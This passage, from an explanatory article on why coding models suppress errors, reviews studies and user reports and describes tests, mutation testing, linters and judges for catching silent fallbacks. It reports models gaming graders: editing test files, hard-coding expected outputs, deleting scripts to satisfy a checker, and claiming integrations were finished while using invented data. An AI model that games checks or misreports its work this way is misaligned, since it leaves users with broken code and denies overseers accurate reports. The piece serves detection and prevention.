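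Liu and colleagues also trained a model without the coarse reward, which punishes a runtime error more than a failed test. It solved 1.38% of the problems on the first try, compared with 1.45% for the full method. This experiment comes close to testing whether reinforcement learning on tests teaches models to swallow errors, but they reported only how many problems each model solved. The training also kept the penalty on individual lines, so it still punished crashes.

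*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment that varied only the strength of the tests. Zhang trained two groups of copies of a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks, with eight attempts per group. One group earned rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a separate set of about 100 tests per task. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models.

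The situation in the worked example, where only undeserving attempts pass, was fairly common. Depending on the model, 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with at least one attempt that passed the weak tests had none that would also have passed the larger, stronger set. Every positive advantage in those groups went to programs that the stronger tests rejected. Some of these programs were correct, because the stronger tests also had faults. In the first model's training, Zhang judged 47.57% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests to be wrong.

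But the share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed about the same during training in two models and fell in the third, and doubling the length of training made no difference. On most of the tasks Zhang examined closely, the models had produced the same wrong outputs before training. Models trained on weak tests did nearly as well on new tasks as models trained on strong tests, with a gap of 0.20 percentage points for the main model. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ones.

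If the same holds for error suppression, training on weak tests would preserve a habit that came from elsewhere. But Zhang did not count exception handlers, and the experiment was poorly suited to finding them. The tasks were short functions with tests that mostly compare exact values, so a handler that returned a default value would seldom pass. The models were also small (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and trained only briefly. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

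Evidence from a much larger model points towards reinforcement learning, though it concerns a different question. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, to measure how much each version adapted its code to what it believed a grader rewarded. For one test, they trained a copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers try/except with a fallback value and users prefer code that stops at an error. They trained another copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. A model that writes more exception handlers when it believes that the grader likes them and users don't is siding with the grader.

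The researchers repeated this with two other style choices, the type of quotation marks and the way of building lists. Averaged over all three, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. Preferences changed much less over training when the invented documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. More reinforcement learning made o3's coding style depend more on its beliefs about the grader. The result doesn't show that o3 wrote more exception handlers by default, because the researchers had planted those beliefs, and a version taught that the grader preferred fail-fast code would have moved toward that style instead.

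Højmark and colleagues also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a copy that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks graded by unit tests. The copy had learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, it followed the supposed grader's preferences on error handling more than the original model did. Training that rewarded cheating on tests therefore affected how a model decides whether to catch exceptions. Because the cheating consisted of editing tests, the training could have had this effect without rewarding any exception handler.

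Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* reports a related pattern, seen while training and evaluating large coding agents. The agents guess which tests the evaluation will run, write a few easy ones of their own, and stop as soon as those pass. Fu gives an example from MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, in which an agent tests only that an empty list gives an empty list and then writes a function that always returns an empty list. Like a silent fallback, the function is useless but passes the test, though it doesn't need to suppress an error to do so. Fu considers the cause of such behaviour still unclear.

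An experiment by Wong and colleagues suggests that training can reward a model for removing error signals. Their model learned to write checks that never report a failure. But they had deliberately let it take over its own evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary tests teach this behavior.

*Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) describes an accidental loophole in a reward. The researchers trained a small model to repair scripts in PowerShell, a language for administering computers, and gave it a higher reward when an automatic checker reported fewer problems. Some intermediate versions of the model deleted most or all of the script, which left the checker with nothing to report. The researchers then penalized empty scripts and rewarded similarity to a reference repair.

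However, the same behaviour had appeared before the reinforcement learning. GPT-4o had written repaired scripts for the small model to imitate. In a manual check of 50 repairs of insecure scripts, two had removed the script's contents and still passed the checker. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened a trick that the small model first learned by imitation, which would match Zhang's explanation.

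None of these studies isolates the effect of reinforcement learning on error suppression. An experiment could do so by using Zhang's design with different tests and tasks. Copies of one model would train on the same repository tasks, some with tests that only check for crashes and others with stricter tests that check values and require the code to raise errors. A third group would get the stricter tests and a graded reward that penalizes crashes more than wrong answers. Researchers would then count the silent fallbacks each copy writes in unrelated tasks and compare the counts with those of the model before training. If only the copies with crash-only tests or the extra crash penalty wrote more of them, the rewards would be the cause. If all the copies stayed close to the original model, imitation or earlier training would better explain error suppression.

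## Why do developers complain about it?

A post on X of 9 October 2025, which drew almost 6,900 likes, helped popularize the theory that reinforcement learning makes models avoid errors. In it, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know what the labs were doing to language models during reinforcement learning, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely. He called exceptions a normal part of healthy development and asked people to sign a mock petition for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions".

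A second post that day showed a Python function that divides one number by another, checks for every conceivable mishap and, on success, logs the message "Division succeeded without known trauma". In a Hacker News thread about the code, which the site frontpage reproduces, some programmers took the function for real model output, and Karpathy had to explain that it was an exaggerated joke. ChatGPT had written it as satire, so it isn't evidence of what a model writes by default.

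The joke does contain a real type of mistake. One check returns infinity if the first number is more than half the largest that Python can store. Plain division of 10^308 by 10^10 correctly gives 10^298, but the function would return infinity. A commenter called falcor84 objected to this check.

### What users report

The joke reflected problems that people described in their own work. One commenter, mewpmewp2, constantly ran into handlers that failed silently or returned a made-up response, so the system misbehaved later with no clue to the cause. CoinAnole, replying to Karpathy, reported that all the recent major models did this and even replaced unexpected values with fake ones so that a function could never fail.

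Another commenter, ziml77, writes scripts that move data between systems. For a required setting called `foo`, ziml77 wanted `config["foo"]`, but the models tended to write `config.get("foo")`, followed by a check that printed a message and returned `False`. ziml77 saw no point in the check, because the error trace would show what was wrong.

The most detailed account, *After months with Claude Code, the biggest time sink isn't bugs*, summarizes one user's experience with Anthropic's coding agent. According to the summary, a program's login to an outside service had failed from the start, but a handler caught the failure and returned sample data, and nobody noticed for three days. The agent also sometimes reported an integration as finished when it had used invented data instead of the real connection. The user could fix a crash with an error trace in five minutes, whereas silent fake data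 could take up a whole afternoon. The user objected to fallbacks only when they were undisclosed.

*AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that reports a small test of one task. The article's writer, Jamie Twiss, asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that used a column missing from its data, a problem that no change to the code could solve. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks. Twiss presents the test as an example of a shift from obvious failures to code that runs without errors but is subtly wrong.

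The rest of the evidence is anecdotal. People who are annoyed are more likely to post, and nobody in the thread counted how many handlers a model wrote or how many of them were unnecessary. The users also disagree about which models are to blame. One user, iagooar, had the problem with Claude models but never with GPT-5, while CoinAnole blamed all the models. The thread is more than a year old, and the companies have released newer models since. Its complaints do fit the GitHub count by Liu and colleagues, in which broad handlers were the most common problem.

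### How a failed query becomes a bill

The complaints are easier to understand with an example. Suppose a shop's checkout looks up each price in a database with this function:

```python
def get_price(db, product_id):
    try:
        return db.fetch_price(product_id)
    except Exception as e:
        logger.warning("No price for %s, using 0: %s", product_id, e)
        return 0
```

Ben buys a lamp for 80 euros and a bulb for 5. The database connection drops for a second while the program looks up the lamp's price, so the query raises an exception. The handler writes a warning to the log and returns 0. The connection comes back, and the program finds the right price for the bulb.

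The next function adds up the prices and gets 5 euros. It accepts a price of 0 because the shop also sends out free catalogues. Another function works out the delivery charge, which is 6 euros for orders under 50 euros and nothing for larger ones. The payment function then charges Ben's card, and the program saves the order with the prices it used.

| Step | With the right price | After the failed query |
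|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 80 | 0 |
| Bulb | 5 | 5 |
| Goods total | 85 | 5 |
| Delivery | 0 | 6 |
| Ben's bill | 85 | 11 |
| Refund if Ben returns the lamp | 80 | 0 |

The shop has lost 74 euros, and Ben has paid for delivery that should have been free. Every function after `get_price` handled the number it received correctly. If Ben returns the lamp, the refund program will refund him nothing, based on the saved order. The month's sales figures also include a lamp sold for 0 euros, which lowers the average price that the shop's buyers use to plan the next order.

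Ben is unlikely to complain about a bill that is too low. If a bookkeeper notices the odd order weeks later, they will probably start by looking up the lamp in the database, where the price is still 80 euros, as it always was. Running the checkout again gives the right bill. The only trace of the cause is one line in an old log, which nobody would search for unless they already suspected a failed query.

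The tests keep passing, even if one of them makes a strong assertion, such as that a lamp and a bulb together cost 85 euros. The test database never loses its connection, so `get_price` returns 80 and the handler never runs.

Without the handler, Ben would have seen an error page. He might have tried again a minute later or bought his lamp elsewhere. But the developers would have immediately received an error trace pointing to the failed query.

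### What it costs the reviewer

A reviewer who wants to keep such a function out of the program has to find out whether the query can fail, what the callers will do with a 0, and whether anybody would notice. The answers are usually in other files, as with the `lookup` function that was harmless in a forum and ruinous in a bank. If a patch has twelve handlers, the reviewer has to do this twelve times, and may find that most of the handlers do no harm.

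In the Hacker News thread, Simon Willison (simonw) disliked such code because it accumulates code paths that have never run and may behave strangely when they do. It is also harder to review. Running the tests seldom helps the reviewer because, as Dipongkor and colleagues found, the projects' tests never execute most of the error-handling lines that agents add in Python. Another commenter, jampekka, described code that repeatedly checks whether the same value is missing, which makes it hard to read even for a model.

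Unneeded handlers also make the needed ones less informative. When a careful programmer writes a handler for a timeout, a later reader can infer that timeouts happen there. If a model wraps everything in handlers, the reader learns nothing from any one of them and has to find out which failures are real. In the models' defence, a commenter called furyofantares argued that neither a person nor a model can always tell from a piece of the code whether an error can occur, or whether the program should then crash, because this often depends on how the whole application works.

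### Failures in human-written systems

The strongest data on the harm caused by badly handled errors predates coding models. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied five widely used distributed systems (software that runs on many machines at once). Cassandra, HBase, HDFS and Hadoop MapReduce are written in Java, and Redis is written in C. The researchers randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported since 2010. Two people separately read the report, discussion, logs and code for each failure, and the team reproduced 73 of them.

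Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Only 25% of the other failures involved faulty error handling.

The 92% covers every kind of faulty error handling, not only suppression. The closest figure for suppression is the 25% of catastrophic failures in which the code ignored the error or only logged it. A further 8% came from handlers that caught too much and then shut down the whole cluster. In HDFS, a handler meant for one incompatible version caught every possible exception, so a temporary error in the central server brought down all the machines that stored data. In another 2%, the programmer had left a "TODO" comment where the response should have been.

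One of the ignored errors resembles Ben's order on a larger scale. HBase splits a table's region in two when it grows too large. Here, it had removed the old region's entry from its index, but an unreliable file system then caused an exception, so it never created the new regions. The handler logged "split failed" and carried on, and the data was lost. The developers fixed this by making the handler retry the split.

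All but one of the ignored errors, a case in Redis, had been logged. Logging them did not prevent the failures, and it may not have made the errors easy to find. When Yuan and colleagues reproduced failures with a minimal workload, the median number of log messages per failure was 824.

The study can't show how often a swallowed error does harm, because it sampled only failures. As the researchers acknowledge, this leaves out the many errors that the same systems caught and handled well. The study may also miss much of the damage that users of coding models complain about. Only one of the 44 failures whose symptom was an incorrect result counted as catastrophic, and a wrong bill for one customer would not have qualified. The systems were also mature and had experienced developers. Java's compiler forces programmers to deal with many exceptions, which may have encouraged some of them to write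 empty handlers.

### The missing reason in rejected pull requests

Five studies from 2026 sorted rejected agent pull requests by reason, and none lists hiding an error or fixing only the symptom as a reason. If hidden errors bother maintainers, they might mention them when they reject an agent's work.

Two of the five studies covered only bug fixes, where error suppression would be most likely to appear as a reason for rejection: *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) and *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026). The other three covered all kinds of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) built a list of reasons from scratch, and *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared five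 agents with human developers. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) attributed outcomes only to the agent, the project's workflow or an unknown cause.

| Study | Rejected requests examined | Nearest category to error hiding | No review or no clear reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | 326 fixes | Incorrect or incomplete fix, 15.3% | 8.6% |
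| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 fixes | Incorrect fix, 5.6% | 49.3% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 of all kinds | Incorrect implementation, 3% | 38% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654 of all kinds, 109 of them by people | Bugs or broken compatibility, 1.1% of agents' requests | 67.9% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 of all kinds | Any clear failure by the agent, 35.7% | 33.1% |

A patch that swallowed the reported error would probably fall into one of the categories in the third column, along with every other kind of wrong fix. Alam and colleagues, citing earlier research, say in their introduction that many model-written fixes fail to address root causes, but they don't separate those fixes from the rest in their own twelve reasons. Most of the studies also recorded only one main reason for each request, so if a reviewer objected to a handler in a request that also failed its tests,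 the objection might not be counted.

The last column is a reason to be cautious about the others. The first two studies both sampled rejected fixes from AIDev, a collection of agent pull requests, yet one found no review or reason in 8.6% of cases and the other found no clear reason in 49.3%. Only the first sample included OpenAI's Codex, but much of the gap probably comes from how willing the researchers were to infer a reason. All five studies used AIDev, so they aren't independent confirmations.

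Rejected requests are also the wrong place to look for the handlers that cause the most trouble, because a handler that hides an error well passes the tests and may get past the reviewer into an accepted request. Peralta and colleagues also examined 364 accepted requests and, in 79.1% of them, saw no sign that a reviewer had changed the code or that a reviewer's feedback had led to a revision. Some of these requests no doubt needed no changes, but it's impossible to tell from the record which ones contained a silent fallback that nobody questioned.

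Review comments are a little more promising, because reviewers also write them on accepted pull requests. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) used a language model to sort about 19,000 comments on agents' pull requests. The largest group (38.5%) covered correct behaviour, logic and new features, and another (2.9%) covered security and reliability. An objection to a swallowed exception could belong to either group, so these figures don't show how often reviewers raise one.

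### Users who want the program to keep running

Not everyone in the Hacker News thread shared the annoyance. The commenter constantcrying thought such caution was necessary in critical code, such as in aircraft or medical devices, when nothing is known about the numbers and the caller can't be relied on to catch an exception. Another, cess11, found the parody familiar from mature commercial software, where a little business logic is surrounded by code for handling edge cases. A third, hyperpape, disputed the idea that returning `None` is the safe choice, because the caller still has to check for it, just as it would have to handle an exception.

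Error handling once counted in the models' favour. In July 2024, a reader of the Linux news site LWN dismissed a sceptic by pointing out that the leading models were "quite good about including error handling in code", especially on request (Paf, 2024, *Making information more accessible*). This was an improvement, since missing error handling had been the main fault in the ChatGPT programs that Ren and colleagues examined in 2023.

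Developers also complain about visible crashes. *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (Willison, 2025) describes developers who lose confidence in the whole technology after a model gives them code that calls a nonexistent function. Willison considers these the least harmful of a model's inventions, but a newcomer who sees a demonstration crash may not come back, whereas a demonstration that runs on sample data looks like a success. A company that listened mostly to first impressions would have a reason to prefer the demonstration that runs, even if its long-term users would rather have the crash.

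Some of the disagreement disappears when people say what should happen after the error. One reply to Karpathy welcomed a newer Claude model's defensive style because earlier versions had swallowed so many exceptions. In the Hacker News thread, miki123211 suggested that a model could raise the number of files a program processes, without improving the program, by catching and logging each error. eru replied that someone rescuing files from a failing hard drive wants that behavior, since one damaged file shouldn't stop the rest. orisho proposed letting the error propagate out of the function that reads a file and catching it in the calling loop, which then moves on to the next file.

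Suppose the drive holds 1,000 photos and three are unreadable. A program written orisho's way can copy 997 and then list the other three. A program that suppresses the errors inside the reading function may copy 997 and report that it copied all 1,000. The drive's owner might then throw it away, even though a second attempt could have recovered the missing three.

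## How can tests, linters and reviewers catch it?

Tests can expose error suppression only if an error occurs while they run. The photo program that copies 997 files and reports 1,000 would pass any test in which every photo is readable. Linters and reviewers examine the code, so they can catch suppression without an error occurring, but they have to infer what a handler would do if one did.

### Checking values and requiring errors

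The simplest defence is an assertion that rejects the handler's default value, so "0" is a poor test input for `parse_price`.

Inputs with no right answer need a test that requires an error, like the one for "abc". The course chapter *6.2 Mutation testing* has four tests for a Java function that inverts a fraction. Two of them require an error, including one for 0/2, which has no inverse.

Testing that code raises exceptions when it should takes little more than a list of bad inputs. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, developers give a model examples of when code should raise an exception, without having to spell out the condition. But if the model writes the tests as well as the code, it may write `assert parse_price("abc") == 0.0`, which makes the silent fallback part of the expected behaviour. A reviewer who reads that line can at least see the decision.

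Python can be set to treat every warning as an error during a test run, but this catches only warnings that the code doesn't hide. An "ignore" filter inside a function overrides the setting, and if the warning does become an exception, a broad handler can swallow it.

### Breaking the surroundings on purpose

The test database in the lamp example never lost its connection, so the faulty handler never ran. Fault injection means causing such a failure deliberately. The tester can replace the database with an object that always fails:

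```python
class DroppedConnection:
    def fetch_price(self, product_id):
        raise ConnectionError("database unreachable")

def test_failed_lookup_is_reported():
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        get_price(DroppedConnection(), "lamp")
```

The version of `get_price` that logs a warning and returns 0 fails this test. A similar test could call `load_prices` with the name of a missing file, which would expose the handler that returns sample data.

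Somebody still has to decide what the program should do after the failure. The test above passes only if the code raises a `ConnectionError`, so it would also reject a sensible version that retried and then raised its own, clearer error. A test of the whole checkout could instead assert that the shop does not charge Ben's card when a price is missing. That test would still catch the wrong bill, but the programmer could choose how to handle the failure.

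The last section described a study of 198 failures in distributed systems. In 23% of the catastrophic failures, the mistake was specific to the system, but any test that ran the faulty error-handling code would have exposed it. The study recommends starting from each handler and working backwards to a test that triggers it. Injecting random faults from outside is less efficient, because the program may need a rare sequence of events before a fault does any harm. Hadoop's developers already had a fault-injection framework, and it had probably missed the failures in the study.

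Breaking code on purpose can also expose checks that don't work. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes silent failures in the software that runs a set of language-model agents. One function summarised the results of automatic checks but counted only those marked "fail". Checks that crashed were marked "error", so the function left them out and reported that everything was in order. Later, 67 other checks ran empty code for months because the program was looking for their contents under the wrong name. The developers discovered this only when they broke something on purpose to test a new check, and the check still passed.

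### Planting bugs in the program

Mutation testing puts bugs in the program itself, unlike fault injection, which causes failures in the program's surroundings. A tool makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small bug, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, the tool counts the mutant as killed. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the tests would probably miss a real bug of the same kind.

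The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation Analysis* shows why mutation testing measures more than coverage does. Its example is a function that classifies triangles as equilateral, isosceles or scalene. Two sets of assertions execute the same lines of the function, but one set mostly checks only that a triangle is not equilateral. When a planted bug makes the function return `None` for some isosceles triangles, the weaker set still passes. It would also miss an exception handler that returned `None` after an error.

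A broad handler makes planted bugs harder to kill. This function reads a line from an order, such as "lamp;1,299;2", and multiplies the price by the quantity:

```python
def line_total(line):
    try:
        name, price, count = line.split(";")
        return float(price.replace(",", "")) * int(count)
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

Suppose the only test uses this line and asserts that the result is a `float`. The table compares that test with one that asserts the result equals 2598.0, with and without the handler.

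| Planted bug | Effect without the handler | Type test, no handler | Type test, handler | Exact test, no handler | Exact test, handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split at ":" instead of ";" | crash | killed | survives | killed | killed |
| Remove "." instead of "," | crash | killed | survives | killed | killed |
| Turn "," into a space | crash | killed | survives | killed | killed |
| Add instead of multiplying | 1301.0 | survives | survives | killed | killed |
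| Handler returns 1.0, not 0.0 | (no handler) | | survives | | survives |
| Killed | | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |

With the type test, adding the handler lowers the score from three out of four to zero, because the test killed bugs only when they caused a crash. If a patch lowers the score that far while the tests stay the same, a reviewer has good reason to look for a new handler. The exact test kills all the bugs in the calculation, but the last bug survives because the test never triggers the handler. To kill it, somebody would have to write a test with a bad line, such as "lamp;n/a;2", and decide what the code should do with it.

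*To Kill a Mutant* (2023) found that crashes also account for a substantial share of the mutants that real test suites kill. Adding assertions does not automatically make up for losing those crashes. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) describes a test in a Java validation library with 472 assertions, only 28 of which contribute to the mutation score.

According to *Mutation Operators*, a comparison of mutation tools, the Python tool MutPy plants two kinds of bug in exception handlers. One replaces the handler's body with `pass`, which swallows the error, and the other replaces it with `raise`, which lets the error through. If every test still passes with `raise`, no test needs the handler, and a reviewer of a patch with twelve handlers can ask the author to justify or remove that one. If a test fails, that doesn't show the handler is right. The test that only checks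 whether the shop's catalogue causes a crash would fail too, because the suppressing version of `parse_price` needs its handler to pass that test.

Mutation testing is slow because the tool has to rerun tests for every bug it plants. Google's system saves time by planting only one bug per line, since tests usually catch either all the bugs planted on a line or none of them. Mutation testing also can't replace fault injection, because changing a `*` to a `+` doesn't simulate a failure such as a lost database connection.

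### Tests that the model cannot see

A model can choose a default value that passes the tests it can read. Held-out tests make this harder, and comparing their results with those of the visible tests shows how much the visible tests overstated the program's quality. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison to measure reward hacking on 30 large tasks, in which an agent builds a whole system from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a reader for a common data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

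Each task has a visible suite, with 59 tests on average, that checks one feature at a time. A hidden suite, with 93 tests on average, combines the same features without adding new requirements. If s is the share of tests passed, the gap is

Δ = s(visible) − s(hidden)

A database program that passes all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones therefore has a gap of 65 percentage points.

Nearly every agent got close to full marks on the visible tests, but Claude Code's gaps were still about 43 to 48 points with all three strategies the researchers used to organise its repeated attempts. The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, though size explained only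 about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs into genuine solutions, deliberate exploits, edge-case gaps and "feature isolation", in which each feature works alone but not together with the others. The database program had this last problem, because its separate code for each type of query could not share information when a query combined several types. The worst exploit was a supposed compiler that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Error suppression is not a separate category, though it may have caused some of the edge-case gaps.

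The gap is also an imperfect measure of cheating. A silent fallback that neither suite triggers leaves the gap at zero, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a sign that no hacking has happened. They acknowledge that no finite test suite can certify that a program is correct. An honest attempt at a hard task can also produce a large gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, while the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points.

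In a separate case study that comes closer to error suppression, Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed all of a widely used suite of more than 900 C programs. It also passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests, but only 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from 61 hidden tests that contain invalid programs and require an error. For example, the compiler silently accepted a call that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The cause seems to have been missing checks rather than an exception handler, but a suite made up only of valid programs could not have revealed the problem. Likewise, tests of ordinary code can't reveal that it silently accepts invalid input if they never require an error.

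### Lint rules

A linter searches the code for patterns, so it doesn't need a failure or an expected value. OpenSSF lists versions of the rule against a bare `except` in the Python linters Ruff, Pylint and flake8. This rule is the easiest to satisfy. Sourcery's *Do Not Use Bare Except* suggests replacing a bare `except` with `except Exception`, which still hides nearly every error.

Some linter rules also flag handlers that do nothing with the exception. Astral's linter Ruff has one for handlers that contain only `pass` (Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)*) and another for those that only skip to the next item in a loop (Astral's *try-except-continue (S112)*). Both suggest logging the exception, and Xygeni's *Empty Except Block* marks as "OK" an example that only logs the error. ESLint's *no-empty* rule for JavaScript is even easier to satisfy, since it accepts an empty `catch` block that contains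 a comment.

The strictest of these rules is Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)*, which flags any handler for `Exception` unless the handler raises the exception again or logs it with the error trace. At first, only messages logged as errors or worse counted. A later change, recorded in SemanticDiff's *[flake8-blind-except] Allow more logging methods (BLE001)*, also accepts warnings and less serious messages. The following version of `get_price` therefore satisfies all the Ruff rules above:

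```python
def get_price(db, product_id):
    try:
        return db.fetch_price(product_id)
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("No price for %s", product_id, exc_info=True)
        return 0
```

The last argument adds the error trace to the log. Ben's bill is still 11 euros.

The next table applies the blind-handler and empty-handler rules to some handlers from earlier sections.

| Handler | Rule against blind handlers | Rule against empty handlers | Hides the failure from the caller? |
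|---|---|---|---|
| `except Exception: pass` | flagged | flagged | yes |
| `except Exception`, logs a warning without the trace, returns 0 | flagged | accepted | yes |
| The same, with the trace | accepted | accepted | yes |
| `except ValueError: return 0.0` | accepted | accepted | yes |
| `except Exception`, strips the comma from the price and tries again | flagged | accepted | no |
| `except Exception`, sends one visitor an error page and keeps the server running | flagged | accepted | no |

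The blind-handler rule misses two handlers that hide a failure and flags two that don't. None of these rules checks `item.get("price", 0)`, because it has no exception handler.

A model can also satisfy a linter without fixing the bug. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, includes repairs of style errors, and its Java rules forbid catching generic exceptions. Models did well at narrowing such handlers. The paper's explanation is that the change is small and local, and preserves the program's behaviour in the common case. Narrowing the handler in the suppressing version of `parse_price` would remove the warning, but "1,299" would still become zero.

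A checker can do better by looking at the code around the handler. The team that studied the 198 failures built one for Java, called Aspirator. It warns about handlers that are empty, that only log, that contain a "TODO", or that catch too much and then shut the program down. It gives no warning if the code after an empty handler tests whether the operation worked. It can also ignore chosen exceptions, and the researchers excluded those for missing files because they seldom indicated a real problem. In nine systems with 36,745 handlers, Aspirator found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices, and raised 115 false alarms. It would have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures the team had studied in Java systems. When the researchers ran it on its own code, it found five empty handlers that they had added to make the program compile. As they describe its rule for logging, however, Aspirator would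 miss a handler that logs and then returns 0, because that handler does more than log.

### Detectors that search the syntax tree

Researchers can write a more specialised detector if they know which tricks to expect. One detector of about 300 lines cleans up results on a set of 250 Python puzzles. Each puzzle is a function that checks an answer, and the model has to write a second function whose answer passes the check. The detector's developers had roughly 80 open-weight models try each puzzle ten times. The detector turns the code into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and searches the tree for signs of cheating.

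The detector looks for seven things, including classes with redefined comparison or arithmetic, changes to the checking function, and changes to Python's built-in functions. It also follows renamed copies, so giving a module a new name does not hide a change to it. The developers report that it correctly classified all 70 labelled cheats and all 26 labelled honest solutions.

None of the seven categories covers swallowed errors. Swallowing errors would rarely help a solution pass here anyway, because the checking function has to return `True`, and a default value seldom satisfies it. The perfect score also doesn't come from an independent test, because the developers refined the detector on hundreds of labelled examples. Even on new examples, a detector that wrongly flagged one honest solution in ten would make no mistakes on 26 honest solutions about 6% of the time.

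A similar detector for silent fallbacks could flag any handler that returns a fixed value without raising an exception. It would find the `ValueError` handler that the linters accept. But because the syntax tree doesn't show why a handler returns a fixed value, the detector would also flag the daily report's "Closed today, no price list", which is the right response to a missing file.

### What a judge needs to see

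A person or a language model can consider the reason for a suspicious step if the relevant material is available. Kim and colleagues flagged attempts with simple rules, and only 5.7% of those turned out to be hacks. The false alarms included ordinary debugging with Git, new regression tests and correctly limited special cases. The model judges received the issue, both patches, the suspicious steps, a list of what the hidden test patch contained and a short index of the whole attempt.

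The judge needs to read the issue because the forum's handler for accented names looks like reasonable caution on its own, and the issue describes the crash it hides. The gold patch helps the judge avoid flagging honest work in cases like the closed shop, and the commands show whether the model looked for the cause of the error.

The list doesn't include the calling code, and without it a judge couldn't tell the forum's harmless `None` from the bank's ruinous one. An ordinary reviewer can search the whole project but has no gold patch for comparison.

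Evidence on how well model judges perform is mixed. Gabor and colleagues found that their judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. But Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a collection of 517 attempts covering 54 kinds of hack, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks. Neither result is specific to error suppression, where cases are usually ambiguous.

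### Combining tests with a rubric

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that combines tests with written criteria for good code. Lu, Pan and their colleagues work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks and marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would not accept a patch that failed one. Such a patch scores zero. Otherwise, a patch's score depends on the number and weight of the criteria it meets.

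Tests check whether the patch works, a command checks that the project still builds, and a language model checks the diff against a rubric of questions about its quality. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the project's new logging function and the rest directly to the screen. The output was correct, so testing it could not catch the fault, but a blocker in the rubric did. A maintainer could write a similar blocker for `get_price`, requiring that a failed lookup never produce a price.

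FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they have to fail. This exposes a test that suppresses its own assertion errors, since such a test passes on any code. It does not expose a test that only checks for crashes. For example, the test that only loads the shop's catalogue fails on the original code, as required, and then passes with an exception handler that sets the price to zero.

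Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author has to try, with Devin's help, to pass it with a wrong solution, as a lazy or hostile programmer might. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, to make sure that the criteria accept it. Trying wrong solutions could catch a task that a silent fallback would pass, if the author thinks of trying one.

In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Lu and colleagues don't report how many patches failed because they hid an error. They also describe the benchmark's accuracy inconsistently, claiming 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, a rival benchmark, in one place and 81% fewer misclassifications of all kinds than other leading benchmarks in another. Cognition does not plan to release the tasks, so outsiders can't easily check either claim.

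The method takes too much time for everyday review, since each task took its author more than 40 hours. With less work, a project could write one general question and have a model apply it to every patch. For example, the question could be whether any new code, after a failure, returns a value that a caller could mistake for a real result. The model would need access to the callers to answer it.

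## What makes models do it less?

Prompt instructions and changes to training could both reduce how often a model suppresses errors. Instructions take effect immediately, but only in sessions that include them. If the company that trains the model changes what it rewards, that affects the code of every user. Tests, linters and reviewers deal with suppressed errors only after the model has written them.

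Researchers have run a controlled experiment on instructions, but it also measured many things other than error handling. Most claims about training come from companies describing their own models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to one of its coding models, includes a complete system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. The prompt forbids broad catches, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", such as `get_price` returning 0 when the database connection drops. It tells the model to report errors or pass them on, not to return early on invalid input without a log entry or notification, and to fix the root cause of a problem, not just a symptom.

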